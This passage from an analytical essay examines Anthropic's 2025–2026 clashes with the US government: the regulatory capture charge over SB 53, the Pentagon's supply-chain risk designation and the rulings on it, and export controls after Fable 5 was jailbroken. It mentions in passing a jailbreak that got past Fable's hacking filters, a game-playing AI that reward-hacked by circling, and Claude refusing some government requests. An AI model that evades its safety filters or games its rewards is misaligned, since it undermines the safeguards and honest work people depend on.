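Whether that is capture depends on whether the disclosure is worth having. Any safety rule benefits companies that already take the required measure, because their competitors can no longer gain an advantage by skipping it. Anthropic's gain is a side effect of a useful law if the reports help the public judge the risks, but it is harder to excuse if they are mostly paperwork. The gain is small in either case, since the law caps fines at $1 million per violation and does not prevent anyone from releasing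 a model.

The behaviour of the other large companies is the strongest evidence against the charge. If SB 53 protected the leading developers from competition, Google, Meta and OpenAI should have wanted it too. None of them endorsed it, and Google's trade group argued against it.

### The best case for the charge

The charge is more persuasive as a warning about where Anthropic's policies lead. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws and similar measures were "not enough" but had "felt like all that was possible". Critics can fairly take this as an admission that SB 53 was a first step. By August, Sacks was warning of "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval, and that China would not constrain its own companies in the same way.

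An approval system could raise rivals' costs in ways that SB 53 does not. A delay of several months would hurt a company with a single model more than one that already sells several products, and an established company would have more experience dealing with the regulator. Kahn accepts that large firms comply more easily and have better political connections. He replies that the same is true of food safety rules, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. A rule that deters even one company does more damage to competition when only a handful can enter the market.

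State laws can also multiply. California's exemption for smaller companies does not bind other states, and a company with a large legal department can cope with many different rules better than a startup can. Gizmodo notes that technology companies took this route in the early 2020s, lobbying state legislatures across the country to pass privacy laws that the industry had approved. Anthropic's best answer is that it prefers a single federal standard, which would replace the differing state laws. But it also opposed the moratorium that would have prevented those laws, arguing that Congress was offering nothing in their place.

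Sacks's argument about open models is harder to answer. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot monitor how people use it or take it back. The more governments fear misuse, the more they will prefer models that stay on a company's own servers, as Claude does. Public fear could therefore help Anthropic even if no rule raised a competitor's costs. According to Sacks, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

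Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. He added that open models only partly solve the concentration of power, because people still need expensive computing to train and run them. SB 53 leaves such room, since it does not forbid developers to release a model's weights. A stricter system might not, and Amodei's phrase does not specify how much room the rules should leave.

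Doescher (2026) made the commercial version of the case that October in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, which argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs the industry to remain an "effective oligopoly". The worry is understandable, because investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when its annualized revenue was $47 billion, according to Kahn. Investors who pay about twenty times revenue expect very large future profits, which cheap competitors would reduce.

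This gives Anthropic a motive, but OpenAI and Google had much the same motive in 2025 and did not support SB 53. The comparison helps Anthropic less after September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for slower AI development. If the leading companies eventually agree on rules that bind them all, it will be more reasonable to suspect that the rules suit them all than it was when Anthropic acted alone.

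### Whether the fear is sincere

"Fear-mongering" suggests that Anthropic's leaders exaggerate dangers they do not believe in. Reed Albergotti, a technology journalist, cited his long experience of weighing corporate claims and concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Some older evidence supports this. In December 2016, when both men worked at OpenAI and years before they had their own company to protect, they published an account of an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It learned instead to drive in circles, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because this scored more points than finishing. They saw it as a small example of the safety problem.

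People can sincerely believe in a danger and still favour the remedy that suits them. Albergotti quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but calls the company's mission hypocritical because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem while continuing to build AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly argues that Anthropic is winning the race it says is too fast. But Karpf's conclusion is the opposite of Sacks's. Karpf thinks that if Anthropic's interests make it an unreliable judge, the industry should not regulate itself, and others should take away some of Amodei's power.

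Sacks also had interests of his own. Axios notes that he and others on the White House's AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry, and 404 Media adds that working for the president is a more effective way to shape regulation than endorsing a state bill. These interests make him an unreliable judge of other people's motives, but his economic argument could still be right.

### From "very responsibly" to "perfect little angel"

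Anthropic's relations with the Trump administration got much worse during its contract dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, then improved. After meeting Amodei at a G7 summit, President Trump told Axios that he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly" (Constantin, *Trump says he no longer views Anthropic as a national security threat*, 19 June 2026). Only days earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted foreigners' access to the company's most powerful models.

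On 1 September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, went further in an interview that Axios published the next day, saying, "We trust Anthropic. They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Curi, 2026, *Lutnick: Anthropic is "back on the right side"*). In the published remarks, Lutnick did not ask the company to withdraw its support for SB 53. Amodei was by then asking for stronger rules than SB 53 contained, so officials could evidently forgive a company that still wanted regulation.

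The improved relations lasted less than two weeks. On the weekend of 12–13 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulation. The essay followed several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. On Monday the 14th, Trump wrote on Truth Social that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president. He claimed that his administration had already kept people in AI from doing harm, and named "Dario (Anthropic!)" as an example. He mocked Amodei for now acting like a "perfect little angel", as quoted in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026). He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies.

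The call for a slowdown therefore prompted this attack. The quoted passages do not mention SB 53 or state law. The attack was a consequence of advocating regulation in general, not of disagreeing with other AI leaders, because Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also called for slower development. Trump insulted only Amodei by name. Since the others shared Amodei's position, the reason was probably his prominence on the subject, his politics and the quarrels earlier in the year.

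The administration's reasoning was also inconsistent. In another post that day, Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). Taken literally, this contradicts the capture charge, which holds that the companies would profit from regulation. Vance was closer to Sacks's view. In remarks posted by Rupar (2026), he said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were begging for regulation, and compared it to a Trojan horse. But he also wanted Congress and the White House to agree on rules that dealt with the risks while keeping the country ahead of China (IANS, 2026, *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation*). By then the suspicion had spread from Anthropic to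 every company that asked for rules.

Ten days later, Axios reported that a memo attacking effective altruism was circulating in the White House. Its author, a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and listed Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built its network. Both have denied belonging to the movement. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites sources who said Trump's surrogates considered Amodei an easy target because of his politics and his focus on AI safety. By this account, support for regulation was again one of several reasons for the attacks.

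### What harsh words cost

The attacks of October 2025 had no visible effect on Anthropic's business. The company kept its Pentagon agreement, Claude kept its federal approval, and by August 2026 annualized revenue was $65 billion, more than seven times the figure at the end of 2025. Revenue might have been higher without the attacks, but any loss must have been small compared with that growth.

Officials' statements can still hurt a company financially if they make a harmful act more likely. The expected loss is the increase in the probability of the act multiplied by the loss it would cause. If Sacks's posts had raised the chance of losing the Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, by five percentage points, the expected loss would have been up to $10 million, even if the Pentagon then did nothing. Investors and customers must estimate this risk without knowing what officials intend.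 404 Media described Amodei's October statement as plainly meant to calm investors, and Curi and Caputo described the September memo as worrying for investors because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

However, officials' statements did not reliably predict what came next. Sacks denied in October 2025 that he was targeting the company, and four months later the government excluded it. Lutnick's declaration of trust came less than two weeks before Trump's insult. When officials' attitudes shift this quickly, a single hostile post should change an investor's estimate only slightly, but the shifts themselves are a reason to see the company as risky.

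Access is a more tangible loss. Axios noted that companies out of favour can lose influence over federal policy as well as contracts. When Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, White House officials advised against it, and one told Axios that "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. Anthropic adapted by giving another co-founder, Tom Brown, a larger role. Brown held several conversations with Lutnick to repair the relationship, and at a meeting of G20 ministers in September he praised a post by Trump in favour of data centres. Anthropic was using senior people's time, and some flattery, to regain access that its rivals already had.

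The attacks did not make Anthropic quieter. Amodei went from defending a disclosure law in October 2025 to calling for slower development eleven months later, and on 30 November 2026 he again asked for federal rules on all frontier companies. His proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Anthropic's shares, by then publicly traded, rose sharply that day, according to *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, but a sharp rise would be surprising if shareholders thought another plea for regulation would bring serious punishment.

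## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

President Trump and Hegseth announced the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic on 27 February 2026. This was the first time official hostility visibly damaged the company's business. Two federal courts later disagreed about whether the exclusion was retaliation, but neither traced it to SB 53.

### What a designation does

In the 2011 defence authorisation act, Congress gave the Pentagon power to exclude risky suppliers because it worried that a global market in computer equipment left military systems open to attack. The statute, section 3252 of Title 10, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it, to spy on it or disrupt it. National security systems include those for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. The Pentagon's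 2012 instructions list foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of who might do this.

Once the defence secretary designates a supplier, the Pentagon can exclude it from national security systems as a contractor and as a subcontractor. The secretary has no power over other agencies' purchases, or over contractors whose work does not involve such systems. Government lawyers conceded in court that a defence contractor could still use Claude for its other business. They also conceded that its programmers could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

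A company facing an ordinary ban from federal contracts first gets notice and a formal chance to contest it. Section 3252 omits that procedure but requires other checks. The secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered. The Pentagon's own regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Before Anthropic, the Pentagon had never applied the designation to an American company.

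### How the contract talks failed

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data company with large military contracts. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, was to run for two years. A month later the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, arranged to offer all three branches Claude Gov, a version for national security users.

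Claude Gov had looser terms of use than the commercial product. By January 2026 the terms allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not see what the Pentagon typed into the model.

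In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. From December to March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he said that AI changed what was possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

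The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The practical disagreement was therefore about who should decide. At a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic offered to allow exceptions to its two limits. Michael took this to mean that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission. The offer may have hurt Anthropic more than a flat refusal would have, because Michael later cited it as evidence that the company wanted an "approval role" in military operations.

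Both sides also argued in public. Amodei wrote in January that democracies needed "bright red lines" against AI abuses, and discussed the subject with the New York Times on 12 February. Michael told reporters that an AI company could not sell to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, and then refuse to let it "do Department of War things".

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. In an ultimatum that expired at 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February, he threatened either to make the designation or to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Claude can't easily be both too dangerous for the military to use and too important for it to lose.

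Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

### The order to agencies and the threat to suppliers

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump posted that the "Leftwing nut jobs at Anthropic" had tried to "STRONG-ARM" the Pentagon. He directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help.

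A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and "corporate virtue-signaling". He announced the designation and threatened to go much further by barring all of the military's contractors, suppliers and partners from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this meant that a company could not sell boots to the army if it used Claude to answer customers' questions.

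The government's lawyer agreed at a hearing on 24 March that this part of Hegseth's post had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Judge Rita Lin asked why Hegseth had published it, the lawyer replied, "I don't know." But the government would not agree to an order blocking the threat, so contractors still had some reason to fear it.

Agencies obeyed Trump quickly. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. State Department staff received an internal message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Over the next week, the Treasury ended its use of Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

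The Pentagon produced its formal reasons only after these announcements. Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation on Monday 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. Accounts that give different dates for the designation often describe different steps. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

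### Two statutes and two courts

The notice consisted of two letters. One cited section 3252, and the other cited section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, describes as rarely used. Section 4713 is the newer law and is broader in at least one respect, because it covers sabotage or manipulation by any person, while section 3252 refers to an adversary.

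Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, so it petitioned for review there. Because Section 3252 has no such rule, Anthropic challenged that designation in a trial court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's threat to suppliers. Each court could set aside only the measures before it, so Anthropic had to win both cases to be free of both designations.

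| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Also before the court | Trump's order to agencies; Hegseth's threat to suppliers | Nothing further |
| First ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September |

### Judge Lin's injunction and judgment

To get the March injunction, Anthropic had to show only that it would probably win and would suffer serious harm in the meantime. Lin let the Pentagon stop buying from Anthropic and objected only to the measures that went further. If officials feared that Anthropic would interfere in military decisions, they could have solved the problem by dropping Claude, without also stopping the National Endowment for the Arts from using it to design its website.

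By August, Lin had the government's official file on the decision. She called the file "slim", and its only analysis was Michael's memo. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave judgment for Anthropic on free speech, due process and the limits of the statute.

On free speech, Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military. Lin concluded that the phrase referred to public pressure, because the private talks had been polite and Amodei had offered to help with switching suppliers. Michael was more explicit in his memo, where he complained that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the government had recorded any concern about a supply chain risk until the quarrel became public.

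The security argument had also changed during the case. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that an installed model does not change and that the company cannot reach it or shut it down, and the government did not rebut its evidence. A new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests before anyone can use it. Michael repeated his warning in a sworn declaration on 17 March but left it out of the next one, a week later.

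Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. Lawfare describes a related concern, that the company might build undisclosed guardrails into its products. Lin answered that many other software suppliers could also hide changes in an update. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin found no concrete reason to expect sabotage.

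Lin also held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. His letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures, and Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence.

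On due process, Lin ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. That court had held that the government must let a company answer the evidence before giving it such a label, unless there is a particular need for urgency.

The government won some smaller points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional authority, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

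### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to trust the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

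At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach". The court divided the same way on 25 September. Trump had appointed both judges in the majority, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee, so the split was not simply partisan.

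Katsas mainly argued that the Pentagon could reasonably regard a restricted model as a danger to its operations. He wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In his view, weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, and the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion. The majority also rejected Anthropic's due process claim.

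This argument is stronger than the one in Michael's memo, because a model's training may lead it to refuse a task during an operation without anyone at Anthropic intervening. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. But Claude Gov was a different product, and the Pentagon tested each version on the kinds of tasks it planned to use it for. Any other company's model might also refuse an order. If the Pentagon was worried that Claude was unreliable, it could have stopped using it without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

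Henderson disagreed with the majority's interpretation of the statute, writing that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Lin had interpreted section 3252 in much the same way. The obvious objection to the majority's broader reading is that many suppliers limit how customers may use their products, and the Pentagon could call almost any of them a risk if it needed the product badly enough.

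The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic under the 2018 law, and Hegseth celebrated on X with the words "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". But Lin's judgment still prevented the government from enforcing the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to other agencies, or Hegseth's threat to suppliers.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings, including Lin's.

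The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Three cases are too few to support a strong prediction, but the disagreement between the two courts also makes a rehearing more likely.

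### What Anthropic lost and what it feared losing

Anthropic's executives described the damage in sworn declarations. Most of the large sums in them are forecasts based on the government's measures staying in force.

| What had happened by late March 2026 | What Anthropic feared |
|---|---|
| Several agencies ended or suspended their use of Claude | Public-sector sales, which it had expected to reach several hundred million dollars a year in 2026, would shrink substantially or disappear |
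| One partner, with a multi-million-dollar annual contract, switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration | Revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers would fall by 50–100% |
| Deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled, some prospective customers withdrew, and some existing customers ended contracts | Total revenue in 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" |

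Even the losses that had already happened are hard to add up. A stalled deal may still close, so the hundreds of millions of dollars measure business at risk more than business lost. Anthropic's public-sector revenue had quadrupled between December 2025 and the end of January 2026, and the company had expected it to reach billions of dollars within five years. That makes the fear understandable, but a forecast based on two months of growth is very uncertain.

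Reuters reported in September that Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The sworn figure in Lin's rulings is a prediction of what Anthropic would lose if all its business with federal agencies and defence contractors ended, which Lin's injunction prevented.

The fate of the $200 million agreement is also uncertain. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but government lawyers later told Lin that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. The lawyers had a reason to minimise the harm, though they were also in a good position to know the contracts' status.

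The same lawyers pointed to Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that it had suffered little. Lin largely discounted this because the growth came after she had blocked the measures. She was right about Trump's order and the threat to suppliers. But she had no power over the section 4713 designation, which remained in force while Anthropic's annualised revenue rose to $65 billion in August. If the Pentagon's own exclusion had been crippling, it should have had some visible effect on that revenue.

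The feared loss of several billion dollars would have been a disaster at the end of 2025, when annualised revenue was about $9 billion, but by August it would have been a small part of the total. The D.C. Circuit's description of the financial risk as "relatively contained" has therefore held up well for the designation that survived, though it would have been a poor description of all the measures together.

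### Agencies that kept using the models

Some agencies were using Anthropic's newest model within two months of the ban. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a programme that used its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in software. It had briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it outside the company, and it later gave government partners access. Anthropic offered national security customers free help protecting critical software.

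White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos. Around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cites, the president's budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, and its work is highly sensitive.

Lin considered this inconsistent with really believing that Anthropic might sabotage government systems. An official could want Mythos for finding software flaws and still not trust it in combat, but the bans covered more than combat. Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology for any purpose, and the Pentagon had ordered its removal from all its systems. At a minimum, some officials thought the model was too useful to give up, which limited how much the ban hurt the company.

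### Whether this was a cost of supporting regulation

The government told Lin that "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue". On this view, Anthropic rejected a contract term, the Pentagon stopped trusting it as a supplier, and the result would have been the same if the company had refused without commenting on it. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit had already described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order.

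Hegseth required the same term in every AI contract, so this explains the loss of Pentagon work well, but not why the Treasury had to give up Claude or why Hegseth threatened companies whose business with Anthropic had nothing to do with the military. The D.C. Circuit did not have to explain either measure, because both were being challenged before Judge Lin.

Lin said officials wanted to make "a public example" of a company that had criticised them. That explains why the measures were so broad and why officials announced them on social media before doing the paperwork. But she overstated her case when she called Anthropic's public criticism the principal reason in Michael's memo. Michael listed the terms of service first, then the supposed approval role, and only then complained about the press. The memo better supports the view that both the refusal and the publicity mattered. Anthropic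 could still win on that reading, because the government had to prove that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

The court record contains little about Anthropic's support for AI laws. The Pentagon's file includes Amodei's January essay and his New York Times interview, but the passages that Lin discusses are about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The file also includes Amodei's leaked memo, which named support for AI regulation as one cause of the government's hostility. However, the article that revealed the memo dates from 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, and Lin found no sign that officials knew of the memo before then.

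Lin did not decide a separate claim under the Petition Clause, which protects people who ask the government for something. Her judgment therefore does not directly settle whether the government may punish lobbying.

Some opponents of SB 53 also saw the Pentagon dispute as a separate matter. TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, which had all argued against the bill, joined briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The docket lists one outside brief for the government, from Thayer. A company that had disagreed with its industry on regulation could evidently still get the industry's help when the government threatened a contractor.

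The dispute has a looser connection to regulation. Anthropic wanted a contract to prohibit uses that it thought the law should restrict but did not. If Congress had banned mass surveillance of Americans with AI, a clause allowing "all lawful uses" would already have excluded it, and the two sides would have had less to argue about. But Anthropic sought these limits as a supplier, by refusing to sell on other terms, and a company can support a safety bill without doing that.

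If Lin is right, the exclusion was a political consequence of Anthropic speaking out about military AI and surveillance, not of its endorsing SB 53. The D.C. Circuit's view implies that the exclusion resulted mainly from a contract term.

Other companies might still see the exclusion as a broader warning. Lin thought the intended audience for the punishment was "other AI companies and defense contractors". Trade associations told her that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the punishment would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit the ruling left American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. These fears all concern companies that contradict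 the government or refuse its terms, and a company with no Pentagon contract has less reason to share them.

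## Export controls, investigations and lawsuits

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and the company responded by switching them off for everyone. Export controls and consumer protection inquiries give officials a lot of discretion, so their motives are hard to judge. OpenAI is a useful comparison because it had better relations with the administration but ran into several of the same problems within a few months.

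### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners, who used it to protect software against hackers. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked requests for help with hacking. Engineers call a way around such filters a jailbreak.

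Within two days, researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had found one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

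Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. Officials complained that Amodei would not make himself available, but Anthropic disputed this and said he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the White House's call, Kahn reports. According to press accounts collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

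Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models worldwide.

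### The case that it was a security measure

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had some reasons for distrust unrelated to state AI laws. That spring the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

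Sacks, by then an outside adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had acted "reluctantly" after he refused. He also said anyone who linked the order to Anthropic's earlier disputes was wrong, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

Anthropic had also said repeatedly that models of the Mythos class were too good at hacking for general release, so officials who believed the company had reason to worry about any gap in Fable's safeguards. Sacks said that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and was now putting its consumer product ahead of safety. His criticism is the closest connection between the controls and Anthropic's policy views. But the jailbreak looked serious because of Anthropic's warnings, and a company can warn that its own product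 is dangerous without endorsing any bill.

### The case that it was aimed at Anthropic

The technical grounds for the order were thin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes testing several other models on the software flaws in Amazon's report. Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Keeping these abilities from China could hardly justify the order if a Chinese model already had them.

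Anthropic was defending its own product, but outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

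An official could reply that someone who gets past a filter to do something harmless might later get past it to do something dangerous. Anthropic conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that people would probably find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities, at some point, but it expected the same of every company's safeguards. The administration answered that jailbreaks of other models mattered less because those models were less capable than Mythos. That distinction is reasonable, though Anthropic's tests suggest that the Amazon technique had not unlocked any of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

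The government's handling is harder to defend. Anthropic had told officials several times that it would release Fable on 9 June, and a source close to the company said the officials did not object. The government had also helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. According to Anthropic, officials then demanded the model's withdrawal with 90 minutes' notice. Lutnick gave no details of the threat in the order. Hegseth, whose department had excluded Anthropic in February, wrote on X that every passing day proved him right. Nolan quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, as unable to tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

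The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, that the Commerce Department had never used, according to an expert cited by Reuters. Export control specialists pointed out that Anthropic does not normally send its models abroad; customers use them remotely, and the regulations do not control remote access. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". This shows that officials stretched a law, which they might have done out of either fear or spite.

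### How the controls ended

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after almost nineteen days offline. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also rejected harmless programming requests more often.

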